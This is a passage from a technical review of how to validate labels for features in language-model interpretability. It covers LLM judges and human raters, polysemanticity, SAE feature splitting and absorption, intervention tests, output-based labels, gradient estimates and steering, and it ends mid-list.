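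Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, had a correlation of only 0.52 and found the intruder 27% of the time. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person answered only three to five questions per feature, so these three correlations are imprecise.

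This is good evidence that a strong model can rank features by how recognizable their pattern is, but weaker evidence that it can replace people in judging labels. The task had no labels, and a correlation between averages doesn't show agreement on individual texts or whether one group scored higher overall. People generally scored higher than the models, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the models weren't relying on patterns too convoluted for humans to notice. That may not be true of the much stronger models available now.

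Model judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which averaging over more questions would not fix. In another experiment, the judge had to pick the odd one out of five texts. All five activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When that text was a strong example among weak ones, Llama 3.1 70B picked it only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps the strong example looked like the clearest member of the group, so the judge picked one of the weak ones instead.

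Simpler automated measures can work if researchers first check them against human judgments. Paulo and Belrose used an embedding model with 400 million parameters to score each feature by how similar its activating texts were to one another. These scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human intruder scores at first, and 0.78 after the model was trained on about 300 other features. For image models, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaces the person in a two-choice task with a measure of image similarity and reports a high correlation with human results. Neither method uses the label, so both are better for choosing which features to label than for checking a label.

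The best comparison for labels themselves again comes from *Beyond Top Activations*. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label, or as 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's prior. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends using only the model if you can collect fewer than 100 ratings, combining the two for 100 to 1,000, and using only human ratings above that. These thresholds are probably too favorable to the model, because the validation neurons had fairly unambiguous concepts from a standard image dataset. A label such as "closing brackets in nested code" would need its own comparison.

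It also matters which model is the judge and how old it is. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to rate 100 features per method from 1 to 5 for consistency. Keeping an old judge makes new results comparable with earlier ones, but it also repeats the judge's mistakes. The paper's method scored 4.44 and three of its rivals scored between 4.15 and 4.25, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could shift scores as much as a change of method. A sensible compromise is to score a shared set of labels with both the old judge and a current one, and have people check the cases where they differ.

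### When the writer and the judge share a bias

If an explainer labels a feature "dates" after seeing only full calendar dates, a judge from the same model family may also apply the label only to full dates and predict the activations well. The score would not show that the label misleads a human reader who thinks it includes "Tuesday."

In the crowdsourcing study, the highest-scoring labels came from Linear Explanations, a method that used SigLIP to choose them, and SigLIP also supplied the prior for pooling the human answers. With that prior, the method's average correlation was 0.213, compared with 0.146 for the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect. With the same fixed prior for every image, the averages were 0.114 and 0.098, and the difference was not statistically significant for either image model. Some of this narrowing is expected, because noisier ratings lower all correlations, but the method's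 clear lead depends partly on using a prior from the same model that helped choose its labels.

*SAEExplainer* gives some evidence that a label writer doesn't always benefit from sharing a model family with the model used in the test. In one of its automated tests, gpt-5.4-mini wrote ten sentences from each label, and the score was the share of sentences that raised the feature above half of its recorded maximum. Claude's labels scored higher than GPT-5's in all six layers tested, though only slightly in some, even though GPT-5 and gpt-5.4-mini are both OpenAI models. The score depends on the feature's real activations, which leaves less room for favouritism than a judge's opinion does.

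Researchers can test whether judges favor their own family's labels by having two model families label the same features and judge both sets. If judge A scores its own family's labels 0.84 and B's labels 0.78, while judge B scores both sets 0.80, the judges disagree by 0.06 about how much better A's labels are. This doesn't reveal which judge is biased, so people still need to rate a sample. Using a judge from a different family is a useful precaution, but models trained on similar text can share misunderstandings. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that risk in using GPT-4 to sort another model's features, and report that relabeling with a different model left their main pattern unchanged.

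### Choosing raters and pooling their answers

A few careful raters are usually better than many careless ones. If each rater is wrong 23% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 13% of the time with three raters, 8% with five and 3.5% with nine. If the authors' mistakes are also independent, their kappa of 0.77 implies an error rate of at most 6%, so one such rater would be more accurate than a majority vote of five crowd workers. For an important label, three people who understand the subject seem a good starting point, with more raters for items they disagree on.

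Text also takes longer to judge than images. The crowd workers spent about a second on each image. If a short passage takes six seconds, 540 ratings take 54 minutes and cost about $13 per label at the study's rates, compared with $2.16 for images.

Raters should not know who wrote a label or whether the text activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* hid the method names, feature numbers and correct answers, and shuffled the features, the questions and the two texts within each question. Paulo and Belrose mixed questions about different features because people remember previous examples, unlike a model that starts each question afresh. Including some labels taken from other features, as in the control for automated scores, will show whether raters are too generous. Raters should not see a model's verdict before giving their own, since that would inflate agreement between the two.

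It is best to keep the individual answers and report the pooled result, the share of items accepted, and kappa. If the pooling uses a model's prior, repeating the calculation with a neutral prior shows how much of the result comes from people's answers.

When a model judges most of the items, a human-checked sample can correct its average. If the judge accepts a share A of the items, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate on the sample are H and F, the estimated true share is

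(A − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a judge decides that a label covers 40% of the texts on which a feature fires. If the judge accepts 95% of the texts that the label does cover (H = 0.95) and 20% of those it doesn't (F = 0.20), the corrected recall is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.27. The sample used to estimate H and F must contain the same kinds of text as the full test, because a judge that rarely accepts random texts by mistake may often accept near-misses.

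## Finding features that respond to several unrelated things

A label is incomplete if it describes only one of the things a feature responds to, and careful judging can't fix that. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Its label could describe only whichever of these happened to be in the explainer's examples. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives a similar example from an image model, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

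### More concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A layer with 1,000 neurons has at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a model can use these for extra concepts. When one concept is present, others then seem slightly present too. This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent from most texts.

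In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five concepts in two numbers. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

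Suppose each of the two numbers is a neuron, and the first concept points straight along neuron 1. The other four concepts point 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° away from it, so neuron 1 takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 on the five concepts. It fires strongly on the first concept and weakly on two others, but a label written from its strongest activations would mention only the first concept.

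Superposition is not the only possible cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves prove it.

### Why the strongest examples hide a second meaning

A fairly small difference in activation strength can completely hide one of a feature's meanings. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 texts about chess and 1,000 about plumbing. Its activations average 10 for chess and 8 for plumbing, each with a standard deviation of 1. The 20 texts that activate it most strongly will almost always all be about chess, although half of the texts it fires on are about plumbing.

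As in the "2000 and 2001" example, random test texts probably won't reveal the problem either, because they rarely contain the second meaning. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on rare mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles but whose label covers only Socrates.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) were the first to show clearly that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the texts a researcher uses. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described characters taking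 a document or a business card out of a pocket or briefcase.

Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The paper's counts add up to only 25 sets, so this average probably comes from few neurons.

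The annotators found patterns just as often (in 82% of sets) for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. A recognizable pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentence in any direction tends to have similar neighbors, and the sentences from each dataset occupy their own region. Some sentences are also extreme in many directions at once. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten examples for 56 of the 768 neurons. The effect persisted, however, when the most unusual tenth of the Quora sentences was removed.

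This makes neuron 221 an imperfect example of a feature with three meanings. The ranges of the top ten activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of comparisons, so the strongest sentences in one collection may be weak compared with those in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. It also helps to record the activation values, so that readers don't assume the strongest sentences in a collection of novels are strong overall.

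### What sparse autoencoders improved

An SAE can have more features than a layer has neurons, so fewer concepts have to share one. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which are much closer to having a single meaning than the neurons are.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measured the difference with four scores for how well a label fits its feature:

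- Clarity: a model writes texts from the label, and the score measures how reliably they activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness: a model rates ordinary texts from different parts of the activation range for whether they contain the labeled concept. The score measures how well the activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it.
- Purity: this uses the same rated texts, but measures whether the strongest activations belong only to the concept.
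- Faithfulness: this measures whether changing the feature's value makes the model write more about the concept, so it requires an intervention.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Purity is the average precision. To compute it, the researcher ranks the texts from strongest to weakest activation. For each text that contains the concept, the researcher calculates what share of the texts up to and including that one contain it. The researcher then averages these shares.

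Only purity falls much when a feature also responds to a second, unrelated concept. Suppose a feature labeled "chess" fires on 10 texts about chess, fires more strongly on 10 about plumbing, and stays at zero on 980 others. Each chess text activates the feature more strongly than 980 of the 990 texts without chess, so the AUC is 0.99 and responsiveness is 0.98. But purity is only 0.33, because all 10 plumbing texts rank above the first chess text.

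Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 features per model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the averages for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with labels written by the same method.

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The SAE features are purer than the neurons, but by less than one might expect, and quadrupling the size of the SAE did not make them purer. The features' lower clarity suggests that their meanings are harder to put into words. One feature in the study fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". That label is close enough for ordinary texts, but texts written from it don't activate the feature.

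Simulation scores are a poor guide to purity. Among labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because the model that wrote these labels had been trained on labels with high simulation scores.

### Why some mixing remains

SAE training can reward merging concepts that often occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out an idealized case with three concepts and an SAE that has only two features. Call the concepts salt, pepper and rain. The SAE can give pepper and rain a feature each and ignore salt, or it can use one feature for salt and pepper together and another for rain. If both features may be active at once, the merged version makes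 smaller errors when

P(pepper and salt) > P(pepper without salt)

So merging is better if more than half of the texts about pepper also mention salt. Real SAEs have thousands of features, and real concepts are less tidy, so the result explains why merging tends to happen but doesn't predict how often. Features merged this way should also be fairly easy to describe, since concepts that occur together are usually related.

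Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether the scores in *SAEBench* track polysemanticity. Their theory predicts that one SAE will be more polysemantic than another if it uses fewer active features and reconstructs the model's state better. Automated interpretability scores for one type of SAE contradicted this in 89% of such pairs, while a random score would contradict it in half. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the theory describes the best possible SAE for each number of active features, and a badly trained SAE can be worse in every respect, including polysemanticity.

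### Grouping the activating texts

Low purity could mean that the feature has a second meaning or just that the label is too narrow. To find out which, a researcher can sort the activating texts into groups.

1. Collect activating texts from several kinds of source, such as web pages, novels and computer code. Draw equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's range above zero.
2. Cut each text to a short window around the token where the feature fires most strongly, and group the windows by similarity, using an embedding model and a clustering algorithm.
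3. Have an explainer or a person label each group without seeing the others.
4. Merge groups whose labels mean the same thing.
5. On new texts, score each label alone, then all of them joined by "or", and then the shortest single label that might cover everything.

The windows should be short because embeddings of long passages mostly reflect their topic. With long windows, a feature that fires on "however" would produce separate groups for sport, law and cooking. Merging groups is necessary because most clustering algorithms return as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the feature has only one meaning.

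*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates a version of the first three steps. Its method, PRISM, takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations in one body of web text, sorts them into five groups, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. PRISM rates a feature as more polysemantic when the five labels differ more in meaning. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

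The PRISM team tested the method on about 60 features from each of four models. A language model wrote ten texts from each label, and the label's score was the AUC for separating those texts from ordinary ones by the feature's activation. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each feature's five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels of Bills and colleagues. But the best of five scores will usually be higher than a single score, even if the labels are no better. Even the best of five labels taken from other features averaged 0.65. The average over all five PRISM labels was also 0.65, compared with 0.52 for labels from other features. PRISM's labels therefore contain information about the feature, but a typical one was no better than the older single label.

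The results were much worse for SAE features. Even the best of five labels averaged only 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma Scope. This may be partly because PRISM averages activation over excerpts of up to 512 tokens, and an SAE feature may fire on only a single token.

Sampling from lower in the activation range had mixed results. For GPT-2 XL, labels from the top quarter of activations scored 0.85, the same as those from the top 1%. Labels from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, about the same as labels for random sentences. The bottom quarter of a neuron's range can include values below zero, so this isn't evidence against sampling weak activations of an SAE feature, but groups found that way need testing on new texts.

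### When a combined label is better

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of the new texts, of which 60 contain academic citations, 30 are in Korean and 10 fit neither description.

| Label | Texts covered | Of these, texts on which the feature fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Korean text | 35 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
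| Academic citations or Korean text | 105 | 90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Academic citations or foreign languages | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The label "academic citations or Korean text" is clearly better than either of its parts. But F1 is lenient towards additions. Adding a second part raises it whenever

precision on the added texts > F1 of the original label / 2

In this example, an addition to the label only needs precision above 0.35 to raise F1. "Foreign languages" adds 80 texts and the feature fires on 30 of them, a precision of 0.38, so F1 rises slightly even though the feature doesn't fire on most of the added texts. Each part of a combined label should therefore have good precision on its own.

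### One broad category or several meanings

Clustering can also split a coherent category. The members of a broad category don't all need to share one property, as long as each shares some properties with others, an idea called family resemblance that underlies Rosch and Mervis's typicality scores. Clustering the examples for a furniture feature might produce one group about lamps and another about beds, which look unrelated until someone thinks of the category.

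A shared property can also be easy to miss. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discusses a feature that matches the descriptions "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". The feature may simply represent yellow, even though counting its matches makes it look polysemantic.

In-between cases help show whether a feature responds to one broad category or to several unrelated things. Suppose a feature fires on weddings and court hearings. Both involve officials and solemn promises, as do citizenship ceremonies and the swearing-in of a mayor. If the feature fires on 16 of 20 texts about these other ceremonies, it probably responds to a broad category, perhaps formal occasions with an oath. If it fires on only one, it more likely has two separate meanings. A wedding held in a courtroom would be a bad test item because it belongs to both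 original groups and should activate the feature either way.

In the earlier verse-number example, ratios were in-between cases because they contain a colon, as verse references and clock times do. The feature fired on only two of ten ratios, which favours two separate meanings, verse references and clock times, over the single label "numbers with a colon".

Sometimes it is unclear whether a feature responds to one concept or several, as with a feature for salt and pepper. The distinction matters less for validating a label than for using the feature to detect a single concept. Puri and colleagues accept a feature that encodes several unrelated topics, as long as the label describes all of them.

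### Splitting: one concept, several features

A feature can also stay at zero on in-between cases because other features respond to them instead. The feature is then narrower than its label, which is the opposite problem from polysemanticity.

This can happen through feature splitting, as when the "San Francisco" feature became eleven features in a larger SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a broad feature as split when several narrower features, with almost no overlap between them, together fire on roughly the same inputs as the broad one.

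In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues looked for features in Gemma Scope SAEs that respond to a word's first letter. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. The label "starts with L" is too broad for either feature, but a narrower label would fix this.

To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier to recognize the letter from its single best feature, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split if adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second feature clearly raised the score for L, but extra features hardly helped for N.

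Some features split by context in ways that a reader would be unlikely to guess from the label. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M that add similar patterns to the model's internal state. One fired 316 times, on "the", and the other fired 57 times, on possessives such as "its" and "whose". They fired together only seven times. Someone who saw only one could easily mistake it for the model's only feature of this kind.

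### Absorption: exceptions without a pattern

In feature absorption, a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, as with the mathematics feature that stays at zero on algebra. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" and detects such words with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fires instead.

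Training causes this because it rewards having few active features. If the model's state for "short" is the sum of a pattern for S-words and a pattern for the word itself, an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- Two active features: 1·d(starts with S) + 1·d(short)
- One active feature: 1·[d(starts with S) + d(short)]

The sums are identical, but the second needs only one feature, so training favours it. The "short" feature then also carries the information about the first letter. In the real SAE, its pattern points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's pattern does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount.

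Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. The SAE learned four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that one concept appeared only together with a second, more general one. After this change, the feature for the general concept no longer fired on inputs where the feature for the specific concept fired.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and it was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over. The measure also doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B.

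A label like "words that start with S, except 'short'" would be awkward, and the real list of exceptions may be long. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that information can be present even when the feature for it is inactive.

To tell absorption from splitting, the researcher can check which other features fire on inputs that the label covers but where the feature stays at zero. If these misses share a property, such as being uppercase, and one other feature covers them, the concept has probably split. If each miss has its own specific feature whose pattern partly points in the general feature's direction, absorption is more likely.

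### Which features to check first

PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature to write the labels and another three to evaluate them, so nobody will run this kind of check on a million features. One option is to start with the features that contribute most. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's contribution by its dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, so if three features are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Activation is very unevenly distributed. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fire most often typically account for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

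Zhang and Wang ranked features by their average dominance over many inputs and sampled features from each quarter of the ranking. A judge read a feature's label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ordered the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. It was less accurate on the most dominant quarter in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap was 5.9 percentage points in BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 in TopK SAEs, two designs that directly limit the number of active features. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, perhaps because they had more features active at once.

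The average gap of 2.3 points is small, though it remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire equally often and when they used longer labels. The gap doesn't prove that dominant features are more polysemantic, because a feature with one clear meaning can still vary in strength for reasons the label doesn't mention. Better evidence comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where the most dominant features were less likely to fire within a single concept. This test didn't require a language model to judge the features.

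Dominance measures a feature's share of the SAE's activation, which may differ from its influence on the model's output. Still, a mistake about a dominant feature distorts the descriptions of more inputs than a mistake about a rare one. It seems sensible to check the most dominant features individually and to report scores for each quarter separately, so that thousands of minor features don't hide problems in the major ones.

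## Testing whether the feature has the effect its label implies

Suppose two features fire on every year and nothing else, and their activations are always equal, but the rest of the model uses only the second. The label "years" is true of both, and they get identical scores on every test that compares a label with activations. Yet changing the first feature has no effect on the model's answers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a two-number version of this example and proves more generally that activations alone don't determine what an intervention will do. To find out, someone has to change the feature or examine how the model responds to it.

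### Swapping a value between two runs

Huang and colleagues use an interchange intervention to test whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its label. The test needs a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on that concept. For a neuron labeled "years", the test could go as follows.

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
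3. Check the answer.

If the answer changes from 2024 to 2001, the neuron carries the year to whatever part of the model computes the answer. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year there, even if it fires on every year. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as predicted. Success on one task is strong evidence for the label, but failure is weaker evidence against it because another task might have succeeded.

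For their audit of GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together account for about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels. They wrote two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of Canada, and made 256 pairs of prompts per task. They swapped neurons in groups, from 1% of the candidates up to all of them. They chose the groups in three ways: by GPT-4's labels and their scores, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept.

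On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as editing random ones. Only the labels about numbers beat random choice. Neurons chosen by activation did far better than both. The labels were therefore less useful for choosing which neurons to edit than you would expect from their F1 of 0.56.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labels, because only the activation-based choice used the test prompts. Some concepts are also rare. Only 0.3% of labels are about time expressions, so unless these neurons are concentrated in a few layers, even the top 1% must consist mostly of neurons with other labels. Numbers, the one success, are also the most common concept, at 13% of labels. But verbs account for 9% and locations for 4%, so rarity doesn't explain why the smallest groups of neurons gave poor results for those two concepts.

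A failed test may also reflect the limits of single neurons more than errors in their labels. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted. Even in the first layer, where the effects were strongest, producing 80% of the effect required changing the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept, or about 1,280 of the layer's 6,400. Even a perfectly labeled neuron would therefore fail the test on its own, because the model spreads the information over many neurons. The comparison between groups of equal size is fairer, but the labels did badly there too.

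Other units can pass this kind of test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and put a California feature in its place, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Although the features came from a second network trained to imitate the model, the model itself gave the changed answer. This is much better evidence that the model uses the feature to represent Texas than a high score on texts about Texas would be.

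### Labels that describe the output

Some features have an obvious effect but no obvious trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next. Those contexts are hard to summarize, and the feature's input label has a detection score of only 0.6.

They label such features by their effects. They cut each prompt off at the first token on which the feature fires, increase the feature's value there, and list the tokens that become more probable. An explainer summarizes the lists. In one example from their instructions to the explainer, "4", "10" and "40" become more likely after "Given 4x is less than 10," and the label is "numbers".

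Intervention scoring then tests the label on new prompts. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature increased. A second model reads both continuations and assigns a probability to the label:

score = average log p(label | text with the change) − average log p(label | text without it)

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the normal text and 8% after the changed text, that prompt contributes log(8/2) ≈ 1.39 to the score. A score of zero means the change made the label no easier to guess.

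A strong enough push can make almost any feature look easy to describe, because the model then produces the same few tokens every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only when the pushes are equally strong, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In these comparisons, real features scored higher than features from a random SAE, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones.

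Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with poor input labels tended to have slightly better output labels. The two scores evaluate different labels for each feature, so this correlation doesn't show how well an input label predicts the feature's effect.

A cheaper approach needs no text at all. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, credit it to Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), whose paper is *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. A language model turns its final internal state into a score for every token by multiplying the state by a large table of weights, U. Multiplying a feature's own pattern d by the same table gives

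token scores = d · U

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature promotes directly. The multiplication takes little compute, but it misses any effect that depends on later layers, which matters most for features early in the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the highest-scoring tokens to improve labels written by a language model. Another of their methods, Token Change, uses the tokens whose scores change when they intervene on the feature.

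### Two true labels for one feature

An input label and an output label can both be true of the same feature even if they have little in common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that writes and tests both labels, then describes the connection between them. They ran it on 250 Gemma Scope features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, with up to ten rounds of revision per feature.

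The agent tests the input label on texts that should activate the feature and on near-misses that shouldn't. For the output label, it compares the label with the tokens whose scores rise or fall when it increases the feature:

output score = (rises that the label covers − falls that the label covers) / all rises

Suppose the rises in token scores add up to 10. Tokens that fit the label account for 7 of that, but the scores of other tokens that fit it fall by a total of 2. The output score is (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5, which is just enough to pass.

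On 100 features, the agent's output labels averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change. The agent used about 150 times as many tokens per feature, although it also used them to write the input label and describe the connection. It could adjust the strength and position of the intervention while revising its labels, so some of its advantage may come from finding conditions that suited the label.

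Both labels passed for 215 of the 250 features. Liu and colleagues classified the two labels as equivalent for only 29.3% of these, as different but clearly connected concepts for 63.7%, and as unconnected for the other 7%.

| The feature fires on | It promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Equivalent |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Connected |
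| Eligibility for programs | "apply", "file" | Connected |
| Trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" | Connected |
| "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" | None found |

The percentages depend on how broadly someone defines a concept. One feature fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes". Liu and colleagues count the citations and the promoted words as different concepts, but the label "legal references" would cover both. A language model classified the features, with some author review, and a stricter or looser reviewer could move many features between the first two groups. Still, most of the examples make sense for a model that predicts the next token. After text about tourism, for example, the name of a destination is a more useful prediction than another word for tourism.

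The second label can also help select features for steering. Liu and colleagues took 500 features that already had concept labels and used the agent's results to predict which ones could steer the model towards their concepts. Across different cut-offs, the selected features had steering scores 23.2% higher on average than the unselected set.

### Reading both ends from the weights

Liu and Deng explain that the two labels can differ because a feature's encoder pattern, which determines when it fires, is separate from the decoder pattern d that it adds to the model's state. Comparing the encoder pattern with the model's table of input tokens shows which tokens should activate the feature, and comparing d with the output table shows which tokens the feature should promote.

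Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models qualify by the output comparison. That share depends heavily on the thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer. The change in the share with depth is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers qualify by the output comparison, but more than half do in the last layer. The share that qualifies by the input comparison starts high and is negligible after the first third of the model. For that model, an input label seems the natural choice in early layers and an output label in late ones.

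To check the predicted effects, they set 100 semantic features per layer to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. They paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one of similar size that fired at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

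This is good evidence that the token lists predict real effects, although the result is unsurprising because Liu and Deng picked features whose patterns point towards particular tokens. It also doesn't test a label in ordinary language, which someone would still have to write from the list.

Some features have a role that neither list reveals. Attention determines which earlier tokens a model draws information from. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should redirect the next layer's attention, then removed them. The median effect on what a token attends to was between 43 and 2,161 times that of removing a matched feature. Such a feature can be important without promoting any recognizable word, so a failed output label doesn't mean the feature has no effect.

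### Estimating effects from gradients

Running the model again for every feature is expensive. Guo and colleagues estimate the effects of many features at once from the gradient g, which measures how much the model's score for an answer would change if each number in its internal state increased slightly. Removing a feature with activation f at one position should change the answer's score by about

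−f · (d · g)

If the activation is 4 and d · g is 0.05, removing the feature should lower the score by about 0.2. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, and the same gradient can be used for every feature at that layer.

In tests on four combinations of model and SAE, when removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted in 91% to 97% of cases whether the answer would become more or less likely. Predictions from a linear fit between activations and the answer's score were right in only 17% to 35% of cases.

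The second range is below the 50% expected from guessing because the linear fit often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. The fit used only activations at the final position, while many of the features fire earlier in the prompt. A better linear fit would probably close part of the gap. But the lesson for labels still seems right, since a high detection or simulation score also comes from activations alone.

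A feature's activation can be a misleading guide to its effect on the model's output. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method had ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this prompt afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the ranking is this far off.

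The estimate is reliable only for moderate changes to a feature's activation. It worked well for changes about as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, but at five times that size, it was off by more than half of the estimated effect for most features. Steering demonstrations often use changes that large, so researchers need to measure their effects directly.

### Steering as a test of a label

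The most intuitive test of a feature's effect is steering, which means increasing or decreasing the feature while the model generates text, then checking whether the text changes as the label implies. FADE's faithfulness score automates a version of this test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried steering on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public SAEs and Neuronpedia's labels.

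Steering worked well for a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the feature was increased using a steering coefficient of 2, the model wrote about coffee.

Other results were less predictable:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
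- A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, where the grammar also began to break down.
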